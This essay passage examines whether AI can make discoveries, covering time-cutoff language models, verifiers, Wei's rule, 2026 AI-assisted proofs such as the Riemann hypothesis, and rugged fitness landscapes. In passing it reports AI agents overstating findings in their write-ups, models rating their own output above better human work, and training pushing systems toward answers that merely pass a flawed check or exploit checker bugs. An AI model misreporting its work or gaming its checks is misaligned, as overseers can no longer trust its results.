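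The example also relies on hindsight, since inventors of perpetual motion machines defied the evidence just as stubbornly and failed. A model trained on the texts available in 1633 would also have learned to continue the arguments of Galileo's supporters. A system can predict what most people would write without believing it, and reinforcement learning can reward answers for passing a test rather than for being popular.

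### Models that stop in the past

One way to settle the argument is to leave a discovery out of a machine's training data and see whether the machine makes it. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), he expects a system to pass the test within a decade.

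The 1911 date makes the test easier than it sounds, because Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and a well-stocked library from 1911 would include it. In Zahavy's terms, the machine would start after the leap, with the part of the work he thinks a language model could plausibly do.

The Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Hla then gave it observations that had led to quantum mechanics and relativity, along with Einstein's lift thought experiment. One observation was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in packets. But it couldn't build on this answer, and it mostly failed, imitating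 the physics prose of the period without grasping how the phenomena were related.

A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether it could write programs in Python, a language invented some sixty years after its cut-off. They put a few example programs in its input and allowed 100 attempts per problem. It solved a small share of the problems, all with one-line programs or slight changes to an example. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which is a very small step but one that no text from 1930 contained.

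These failures are weak evidence about what stronger systems could do. Scanning software makes many errors in old text, and Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from raw scans as from human transcriptions. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. Training a system as strong as those of late 2026 may need more writing than survives from before 1911.

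A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge leaks into the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Despite filtering, talkie's output shows some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and warns that even a correct answer about an event before the cut-off may come from a later source. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that instructing a modern model to ignore later knowledge doesn't reliably work.

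Researchers can also disguise the discovery by replacing its names. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to choose which of two competing explanations reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. Three cases were historical, such as whether dark energy or dust makes distant supernovae look faint, and two were invented. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names, but 48% of the time, no better than chance, when every name was replaced. The exception was relativity, where it scored 100% with either set of names because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

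Memory probably explains only part of that drop, because accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on the two invented cases, which the model could not have read about. Replacing the names must have removed some of the meaning as well as the historical associations. The test was also small, with 60 trials in each condition.

Hindsight also affects the people who set such tests. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained observations, and whoever picks out the photoelectric effect for a model has already done some of the discoverer's work. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests testing models in artificial worlds with hidden laws instead. A model can't have already read about those laws, although the designer still decides what kind of law it can find.

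### Inventing a training method

Testing a model on a recent discovery avoids some of these problems, because a full-strength model can be used as long as the discovery was published after its training data end. The research group Epoch AI ran such a test using Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method published in January 2026. The method lets a language model learn from its mistakes by showing it feedback on an attempt, then training its ordinary answers to be closer to what it would have written with that feedback.

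In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe AI agents' attempts to find their own method that worked as well as the human one. The agents could run experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups.

This is better evidence than the historical models provide, since the systems were strong and had not seen the answer. But it covers only one method, and the agents didn't need a new concept on the scale of Mendel's factors to find it, because self-distillation and reinforcement learning were both well known. They failed at something closer to Weitzman's problem of picking a good combination and developing it. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method,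 so we can't tell from their results whether they would have invented it.

Mathematics offers a more favourable case. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom 张 quotes, considers this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions and didn't simply search by brute force. He adds that it drew together ideas already in the mathematical literature. Deutsch describes human conjecture in similar terms.

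## Why it matters whether an answer can be checked

Premise 3 gives two conditions for reasoning to succeed, smooth solution spaces and checkable answers. A problem can meet one without the other. For example, anyone can check a safe's combination by trying the handle, but a wrong combination gives no hint about the right one.

How checkable an answer is depends on the cost, speed, reliability and coverage of the check. A reliable check rarely passes wrong answers or fails right ones. Coverage is how much of what we care about the check tests.

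| Verifier | Time for one check | Typical errors | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Seconds to hours | Rare software bugs | Whether the theorem is the one people meant, or worth proving |
| Software tests | Seconds to hours | Passing a program that fails on an input nobody tried | Anything nobody wrote a test for |
| Expert review of a paper | Hours to days | Reviewers disagree | Usually, whether the experiments would come out the same again |
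| Long trial of a diet | Years | Chance, and people who stray from the diet | Effects nobody measured |

Expert review is less reliable than it may seem. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second run of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

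### Finding an answer and checking one

Computer scientists study the gap between finding an answer and checking one with problems such as 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has *n* statements, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions that each mention three statements, such as "*A* is true, or *B* is false, or *D* is true". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the statements meets every condition. With 300 statements and 1,000 conditions, a computer can check a proposed assignment in at most 3,000 look-ups, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments, or about 10⁹⁰.

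The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where it can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, as it can check an assignment in 3-SAT. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the reverse is true. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that a fast method for problems like 3-SAT would give a fast method for everything in NP, including deciding whether a statement has a formal proof below a given length. If P equals NP and the method is practical, a computer could find any proof short enough for it to check. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

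Many of them also assumed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the worst-case time for 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some constant *c* above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The exponent in the new running time grows more slowly than *n*. The running time can still outgrow every fixed power of *n*, so P versus NP remains open, but the gap between finding a solution and checking one is smaller than the hypothesis implied.

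P versus NP concerns the hardest cases of problems that have an exact check, but many tasks have no such check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how hard tasks are to do with how hard they are to check. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. It takes a moment to propose that people eat only bison and broccoli, but years to find out whether the diet is good for them.

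### Wei's rule

Wei's rule is that AI becomes easier to train on a task the more verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

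The rule follows from how reinforcement learning works, since training needs many accurate scores. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, makes nearly the same argument by describing training as practice. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he adds that the system must be able to start again after each attempt. A program can rerun a failed test, but a doctor can't return a patient to their condition before a failed treatment.

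Wei supports his rule by pointing out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he says, a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks that AI could have failed, and a fair test has to include such tasks.

Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Factoring shows how much depends on "possible to solve". The prime factors of a huge number exist and are easy to check, but a wrong guess scores zero and gives no hint about where to look next. Wei suggests turning pass-or-fail results into a graded score by averaging over many attempts. That doesn't help if every attempt fails, which is the problem Cai and colleagues had to get around. So besides an easy check, the system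 needs some chance of succeeding or a score that shows when it is getting closer.

### Turning guesses into discoveries

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gives a broader account of why checking matters. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his view that discovery has three steps: variation produces different options, evaluation tests them, and selective retention keeps the ones that work. Sutton finds this pattern in evolution, scientific method and planning.

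Sutton argues that an ordinary generative model performs only the first step. It may produce something new and good, but the idea is lost if nothing recognises its value. He does not apply this to every system that contains a language model. He credits AlphaZero, the proof-finding system AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code with true discovery, because a game result, a proof checker or a running program tests what they produce.

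Some arithmetic shows how much the evaluation step contributes. Suppose that one guess in 10,000 is right and a system makes 50,000 independent guesses. The chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%,

and on average about five are. With a perfect verifier, the system has almost certainly made a discovery. Without one, it has a pile of 50,000 guesses that nobody can use.

Now suppose that the verifier passes every right guess but also passes a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. If *p* is the chance that a guess is right, the share of accepted guesses that are right is

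*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Share of wrong guesses that pass | Wrong guesses accepted | Right guesses accepted | Share of accepted guesses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 5 | 1% |

Even with a verifier that catches 99% of wrong answers, about 99% of the accepted answers here are wrong. Making more guesses doesn't improve that share, because ten times as many would leave 50 right answers among 5,000 wrong ones. A second check with the same error rate raises the share of right answers to half, and a third raises it to 99%, if the checks make their mistakes independently. If all three accept the same wrong answers, the second and third add nothing.

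A better guesser also helps. If one guess in 100 is right, the same 1% error rate leaves about half of the accepted answers right. Intelligence can therefore partly make up for a poor verifier, a point missing from Sosin's premise. But training can also make the verifier worse. A system rewarded for passing a check will move towards whatever passes, including wrong answers the check misses, so *f* may rise as training goes on.

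### Mathematics and algorithms in 2026

Mathematics has the most reliable verifiers, and in 2026 AI systems solved problems there that had defeated people for decades.

The disproof of the Jacobian Conjecture is a good example of how short a check can be. The conjecture concerns sets of polynomial formulas such as

*u* = *x* + *y*², *v* = *y*.

We can undo these with *y* = *v* and *x* = *u* − *v*², which are also polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a set of formulas stretches or shrinks the space around each point, and here it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture said that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomial formulas can undo the original ones. One exception is enough to refute this. A computer can check a proposed exception by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Understanding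 a solution may take much longer than checking it. Noahpinion reports that the mathematician Terence Tao turned to AI for help understanding the disproof.

The people and companies involved report different amounts of human help. Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) it states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

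In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time is proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had known since the 1990s how to check a proposed tree that quickly, but not how to find one as quickly without random choices. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work of the model, OpenAI's 6.2 Astra.

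The most famous result was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied what is now called the zeta function, whose zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from its expected value. He proposed that all the zeros, except a well-understood set called the trivial zeros, have a real part of exactly ½. Computers had confirmed this for enormous numbers of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so checking them one by one could never prove it.

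On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an internal version of Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language for proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised Riemann hypothesis about a wider family of functions.

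Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports how long the proof took to find and to check. Alpöge began serious work on 6 October and reached the generalised result on 16 November. The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. After compilation, one independent checker accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes.

But Claude relied on existing mathematics and on Alpöge. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. An August paper on the zeros of the zeta function, which lists Claude (2026) as its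 author, similarly credits Claude with the argument and a person with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

These results also test premise 2, that reasoning can only recombine known facts. In March 2026 Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). A new connection would be recombination in Koestler's sense, while a new type of mathematics would be closer to what Boden called transformation.

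Mathematicians don't yet know which of these the November proof contains. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford compares it with the proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that OpenAI's AI produced in October. He says the October proof uses many things that people had toyed with but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance, he thinks the November proof uses "completely different ingredients". His Oxford colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques.

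Alpöge's own account mostly describes combining methods. As Head Topics summarises it, the breakthrough came on 15 November, when several mathematical methods fitted together, and Claude supplied important ideas for joining them. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) mentions one of these ideas. The argument uses a chain of theta lifts, which carry functions with one kind of symmetry to functions with another, and Claude suggested making the chain's length the square root of a quantity *X*. Similar well-placed choices made the difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with small models, though on a much smaller scale.

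Other mathematicians doubt that AI can do more than this. The Chinese mathematician Xu Wenqiang told 龙 (*数学进入了一个新纪元*, 2026) that AI can combine existing knowledge to solve hard problems but can't yet produce an idea as original as Riemann's use of complex analysis to study primes. Shing-Tung Yau, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thinks AI can't pose important questions. Both spoke within days of the release, before anyone understood the proof, so their remarks are better evidence of what they expect from AI than of what the proof contains.

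Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians know it is correct but don't know what it is. Mathematicians also want to build theories, meaning concepts that explain why things are true. Before people had negative numbers, for example, they could not subtract three from two. Nobody yet knows whether Claude introduced such a concept.

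Either answer would count against the way Sosin uses premise 2. If the proof contains new concepts, the premise is false in any form strong enough to rule out transformation. If the proof only combines known techniques, those techniques were enough to solve a problem that many researchers expected to require new theory, and "only recombination" would be a much looser limit than it sounds, at least in mathematics.

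### Research without a sharp check

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that no program can grade. They took the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. They gave each question to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, further credit for experiments and access to the web. One of the original paper's authors then graded each agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

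The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing hard to follow. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this conclusion a "huge leap".

Yet the agents completed all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, one agent found and fixed the fault. The agents could check a repair like this by seeing whether the machines still crashed. They failed at judging whether an experiment was large enough, when to give up on an idea and whether a result was worth publishing. As Wei's rule would lead us to expect, within the same project they did much better on work that could be clearly checked.

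But the agents did have a kind of verifier, since each could send its draft to another AI system for review. Across about fifteen rounds, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a different approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In Sutton's terms, they had evaluation but made little use of it to produce new variations. A better verifier would not have fixed that by itself, although developers might use one to train agents that respond better.

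Nobody can tell from this study how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The study is also small, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that AI had written the papers. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have appeared since.

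Epoch AI tested six AI models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

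That preference is a serious problem for any plan to let models judge their own research. In the earlier arithmetic, a second check helped only if it made different mistakes from the first. If a model rates its own answers highly for the same reasons it produced them, its check isn't independent and may add little. Experts on the subject are more independent, but they are slow and expensive, and there aren't enough of them to grade 50,000 guesses.

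### What a verifier leaves out

Even a proof checker certifies only what it was built to test. On a Lean discussion forum, Bridger Lee Logan presented a file as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. David Loeffler, a number theorist, pointed out that its last line stated a claim without proving it, and that the claim was not the Riemann hypothesis (Logan and Loeffler, 2025).

Loeffler had helped to write a correct formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes that statement, and a year later people could compare Alpöge's theorem with it.

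The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers accepted the proof, and because some were written by different people in different programming languages, it is very unlikely that one bug made them all accept a faulty proof.

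Proof checkers do have bugs. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that people worried an AI system might exploit one instead of writing the proof. He had not seen an AI system do this unless asked. He built one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and it comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof.

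Most mathematics does not get this much scrutiny. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that a sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers without Lean code, and that for many of the others nobody has systematically tested whether the AI-written code proves what the paper claims.

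Stating exactly what a check should test is harder outside mathematics. In a blog post on verification, Alperen Keles points out that software tests check only the facts that somebody chose to write down, and he doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system. In physics, as Grosso and colleagues explain, a program can become very good at separating real signals from background by learning quirks of the detector. It would score well on data with the same quirks, but its results would be useless as evidence for a new particle. Epoch's study found a similar gap in tests of AI models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 points lower when people graded their work by hand.

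People can also make a field's answers easier to check. Wei's example is writing an answer key or a set of tests in advance, which takes work once and then makes every later check easy. Formal proofs used to be too laborious for most mathematicians. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, explained in September that a formal proof can be many times longer than the human version, and suggested that this was why people had formalised few theorems in the field. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a Lean proof the following month.

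Premise 3 is therefore right that AI has advanced fastest where answers can be checked, but this reflects the verifiers people have built so far as much as the problems themselves. Difficulty in checking answers also limits reasoning itself less than it limits how quickly anyone can learn which reasoning to trust.

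## What makes a solution space smooth, and when that helps

Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* quotes Sosin's other reason for expecting AI to do well at coding, mathematics and administrative work, which is that they have "relatively smooth solution spaces". Smoothness can help someone estimate values that nobody has measured or find a good candidate without trying them all, but a space can suit one of these tasks and not the other.

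### Filling in values between known points

The guess that it was 12°C at noon works only if the temperature doesn't jump between readings. Mathematicians have worked out how many readings such guesses need. Suppose the yield of a chemical reaction depends on *d* settings, such as temperature and pressure, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. We want to estimate the yield at every combination of settings to within an error ε. Let *s* be the number of derivatives of the yield that exist and stay within fixed bounds. If *s* = 1, the slope of the yield is limited; if *s* = 2, the rate at which the slope changes is limited too, and so on.

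1. Divide the space of settings into boxes with sides of length *h*. There are about (1/*h*)ᵈ of them.
2. In each box, fit a polynomial of degree *s* − 1 to some measurements. Its error is on the order of *h*ˢ.
3. To bring the error down to ε, choose *h* = ε^(1/*s*).
4. The number of boxes, and so the order of the number of measurements, is then ε^(−*d*/*s*).

In the worst case, no other choice of measurements improves on this by more than a constant factor. With ε = 0.1 and the constants dropped, the rule gives:

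| Settings (*d*) | Bounded derivatives (*s*) | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 100 |

The dropped constants can be large. A polynomial of degree 4 in ten variables has 1,001 coefficients, so the last case might take about 100,000 measurements, which is still far fewer than ten billion.

This is good support for Sosin's picture of reasoning as filling gaps. If a function has many inputs and little smoothness, intelligence can't replace the missing measurements, because two functions can agree at every measured point and differ in between. But the rule assumes we know nothing else about the function. If the yield depends on only two of the ten settings, a chemist who works out which two needs only about 100 measurements.

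### Searching for one good candidate

Someone who needs only one good candidate can ignore most of the space, as long as failed attempts help narrow down where to look next. Suppose a safe has four dials with ten digits each, giving 10,000 combinations. If the handle turns only when all four digits are right, a burglar needs about 5,000 tries on average. If each dial also clicks at its correct digit, the burglar needs at most 40.

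The silent safe is a *needle in a haystack*, a problem in which a wrong candidate reveals nothing except that it is wrong. With *N* equally likely candidates, the search takes about *N*/2 tries on average, whatever order the searcher chooses. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum computing method that takes on the order of √*N* steps. Other researchers proved that no quantum method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a trillion candidates, Grover's method needs fewer than a million steps, compared with about half a trillion tries for the ordinary search.

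These limits apply to any intelligence, but only when the check is a *black box*, meaning that the searcher can submit candidates but can't see how the check works. A burglar with the safe's blueprints, for example, might open it on the first try. Likewise, you could factor 8,051 by trying one divisor after another, which treats the check as a black box, but it's faster to notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

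David Wolpert and William Macready proved a more general result in 1997, one of the *no free lunch theorems*. They showed that all search methods that never test a candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. For example, if three candidates, A, B and C, can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible ways to assign the scores. If A scores 1, four of these remain. B scores 1 in two of them, and so does C, so A's score gives no reason to test one before the other.

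Gyges argues in *Counting Arguments and AI* that this theorem would make intelligence useless for search only if the problems people want to solve came at random from all possible problems. They don't, and methods that work on one real problem often work on others. Evolution also relies on structure in the problems it solves. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% similar, so mutation and selection could make one from the other without assembling it from scratch. The theorem still rules out a search method that beats the rest on every problem, so any method that does well has to fit the problems it is used on.

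### One parameter for ruggedness

Biologists study evolution as a search that climbs a *fitness landscape*, where the height of each genetic sequence is its fitness. A *peak* is a sequence fitter than all its neighbours, the sequences that differ from it in one place. A smooth landscape has one peak, and a *rugged* one has many.

In the late 1980s Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues devised the NK model, which sets ruggedness with a single parameter, *K*. A sequence has *N* sites, each 0 or 1. Each site makes a random contribution to fitness that depends on its own value and the values of *K* other sites, and total fitness is the sum of these contributions.

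If *K* = 0, each site has a best value whatever the others are. With *N* = 20 there are 1,048,576 sequences, but 21 measurements are enough to find the best one, because you can measure any sequence and then change each site in turn to see whether fitness rises. If *K* = 19, changing one site changes every contribution, so neighbours have unrelated fitness. A sequence is a peak if it is fitter than all 20 of its neighbours. Each of these 21 sequences is equally likely to be the fittest, so the chance of a peak is 1 in 21, and on average there are almost 50,000 peaks. A climber who only goes uphill will soon get stuck on one of them, probably not the highest.

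Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, explain that the number of peaks is a poor guide to how easy a landscape is to climb. Suppose that changing either of two sites alone lowers fitness while changing both raises it, whatever the other sites are. No uphill path can then make both changes one at a time. In an NK landscape with long sequences and a small *K* above zero, traps like this almost certainly block every long uphill path. A completely random landscape has far more peaks but often has a long uphill path, because no pair of sites is a trap everywhere. Adding a slight overall slope towards one sequence to a random landscape makes it very likely that an uphill path leads there.

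Even a landscape with a single peak can be slow to climb. Srivastava and colleagues describe an artificial one with only 120 sites, where a population that made one improvement every second would take longer than the age of the universe to reach the top. They warn that nobody knows whether such landscapes occur in nature.

### Measured protein landscapes

Biologists have also measured real landscapes. In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues studied five mutations that together make bacteria much more resistant to an antibiotic, and built all 32 combinations. The five mutations can occur in 120 orders, but resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them.

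In 2016 Nicholas Wu and colleagues studied four positions in GB1, a small piece of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, which makes 160,000 variants. Traps blocked many of the direct routes to better variants, where each position changes straight to its final amino acid. But uphill detours were often available, in which a position changed to a third amino acid before its final one, or a mutation appeared and was later reversed. A landscape with more options at each position has more ways around an obstacle.

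In 2023, Andrei Papkou and colleagues mapped more than 260,000 versions of the gene for DHFR, an enzyme that bacteria need to grow. They measured how well bacteria with each version grew when exposed to an antibiotic that attacks the enzyme. The landscape had 514 peaks, which makes it very rugged, yet many uphill paths led to the highest ones. Srivastava and colleagues add that the high peaks essentially shared one very large *basin*, the set of starting points from which a climber can reach them without going downhill.

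An uphill path to a peak doesn't make a climber likely to reach it. A climber in a large basin may have paths to several peaks and end up on a lower one. In one set of simulated landscapes, adding options at each site created more uphill paths to the highest peak but made climbers less likely to reach it. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) also notes that the highest peaks are generally harder to find in very rugged landscapes, despite exceptions such as DHFR.

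These landscapes are small parts of much larger ones. GB1 has 56 positions, which allow about 10⁷³ sequences, and Wu and colleagues varied only four positions. Still, the results count against the idea that living things have no smoothness a searcher can use. A protein can be easy to improve step by step, if the searcher measures each step, even when a few measurements would be a poor basis for predicting the rest.

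### Mathematics and code are checkable but rugged

Mathematics and code, Sosin's main examples of smooth spaces, are mostly rugged. The equation *x*² + *y*² = *z*² has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5. If we change the exponents from 2 to 3, it has none. A small change can also alter what a program does, as when talkie turned an encoder into a decoder by changing one sign. One wrong symbol can make a proof invalid or stop a program from running.

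*The Smoothness Hypothesis* (Erik, 2026) measures a domain's roughness by how much a single-token edit can change the meaning of a text. For a sequence *s*, κ(*s*) is the largest such change, and the domain's roughness is the average of κ over the sequences people actually write. Erik ranks ordinary language as smooth, code as middling and theorem proving as rough. One wrong step can invalidate a whole proof, which is a much larger change than replacing "cat" with "dog" usually makes to a sentence.

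The ranking rests mostly on argument because meaning is hard to measure. Erik reports that a standard program for comparing sentences rated mathematical text as smoother than prose. It treated changing a 5 to a 7 as a tiny edit, even though that can make a right answer wrong.

Erik's account does explain how AI can succeed in a rough domain. Predicting the next token teaches a model about meaning most easily where similar texts mean similar things. Reinforcement learning scores finished answers, so it needs a way to calculate the score, but similar answers don't need to have similar scores. Cai and colleagues found that it also needs some answers to score well.

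People also make rugged problems easier by checking parts of an answer separately. Suppose a proof has 100 steps with ten options at each. If we can check only the whole proof, we might have to check 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities. If we could tell at each step which option was right, we would need at most 1,000 checks, as with the clicking safe. Real proof checkers fall between these two cases, because they can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads towards the theorem.

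A good checker also makes it safe to edit a rugged object. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is too long for any human to digest. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that five days after the proof's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines, which also passed the checks. They could try large changes with Claude's help because a checker would catch any that broke the proof.

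Smoothness and checkability therefore vary separately:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | The angle of a solar panel. A meter shows the power at once, and one degree either way hardly matters. | The amount of salt in a diet. Similar amounts have similar effects, but a trial on heart disease takes years. |
| Rugged | A formal proof. A program can check it, but one wrong symbol can ruin it. | A clause in a treaty. One word can decide a dispute that may not arise for decades. |

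Sébastien lists law with coding and mathematics as a smooth domain, but law belongs in more than one cell. Courts try to decide similar cases in similar ways, which makes much legal reasoning smooth, but drafting can be rugged. In 2017 a dairy in Maine lost an appeal over its drivers' overtime pay because a list in the state's law lacked a comma, and it later settled for $5 million. A lawyer can check in minutes whether a cited case exists. It is much harder to check whether an argument is right, because only a court can settle it, and another judge might have decided differently. Most legal argument is therefore smooth but hard to check, which is nearly the reverse of mathematics.

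Sosin may have meant something else by "smooth". Sébastien mentions consistent rules in the summary, and mathematics and code have those. Chess does too, but moving one pawn by one square can turn a won position into a lost one.

### Changing the representation

How rugged a problem is also depends on how we describe it. Imagine a lamp connected to a panel of 20 switches, some of which are live. The lamp is on when an odd number of live switches are up, so flipping any live switch turns it on or off. When most switches are live, settings that differ by one switch usually give opposite results. Predicting the result of each setting from similar ones will therefore work badly, and there are 1,048,576 settings to test.

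Someone who suspects that the lamp depends on whether an odd or even number of live switches are up needs only 21 tests. They put all the switches down and look at the lamp, then flip each switch up and down again to see which ones affect it. After that they can predict the lamp for every setting. Both people have the same panel, but the second describes each setting by how many live switches are up, which makes the problem simple. Somebody had to think of that description, as Mendel had to think of hidden factors, because observation alone didn't supply it.

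Mathematicians often make progress this way. The determinant of a table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* is *ad* − *bc*. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out that the full formula for a table with 13 rows and columns has more than six billion terms. But subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant, so we can repeat this until every entry below the diagonal is zero. The determinant is then the product of the diagonal entries, and the whole calculation takes fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions.

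AI developers can change representations too. Erik notes that the roughness of a domain depends partly on how a model splits text into tokens, and recommends looking for notations in which small edits make small differences. He also suggests that writing out intermediate steps may help a model by replacing one rough jump with several smoother ones. This works only if the steps are smoother, because five steps that can each double an error can together multiply it by 32.

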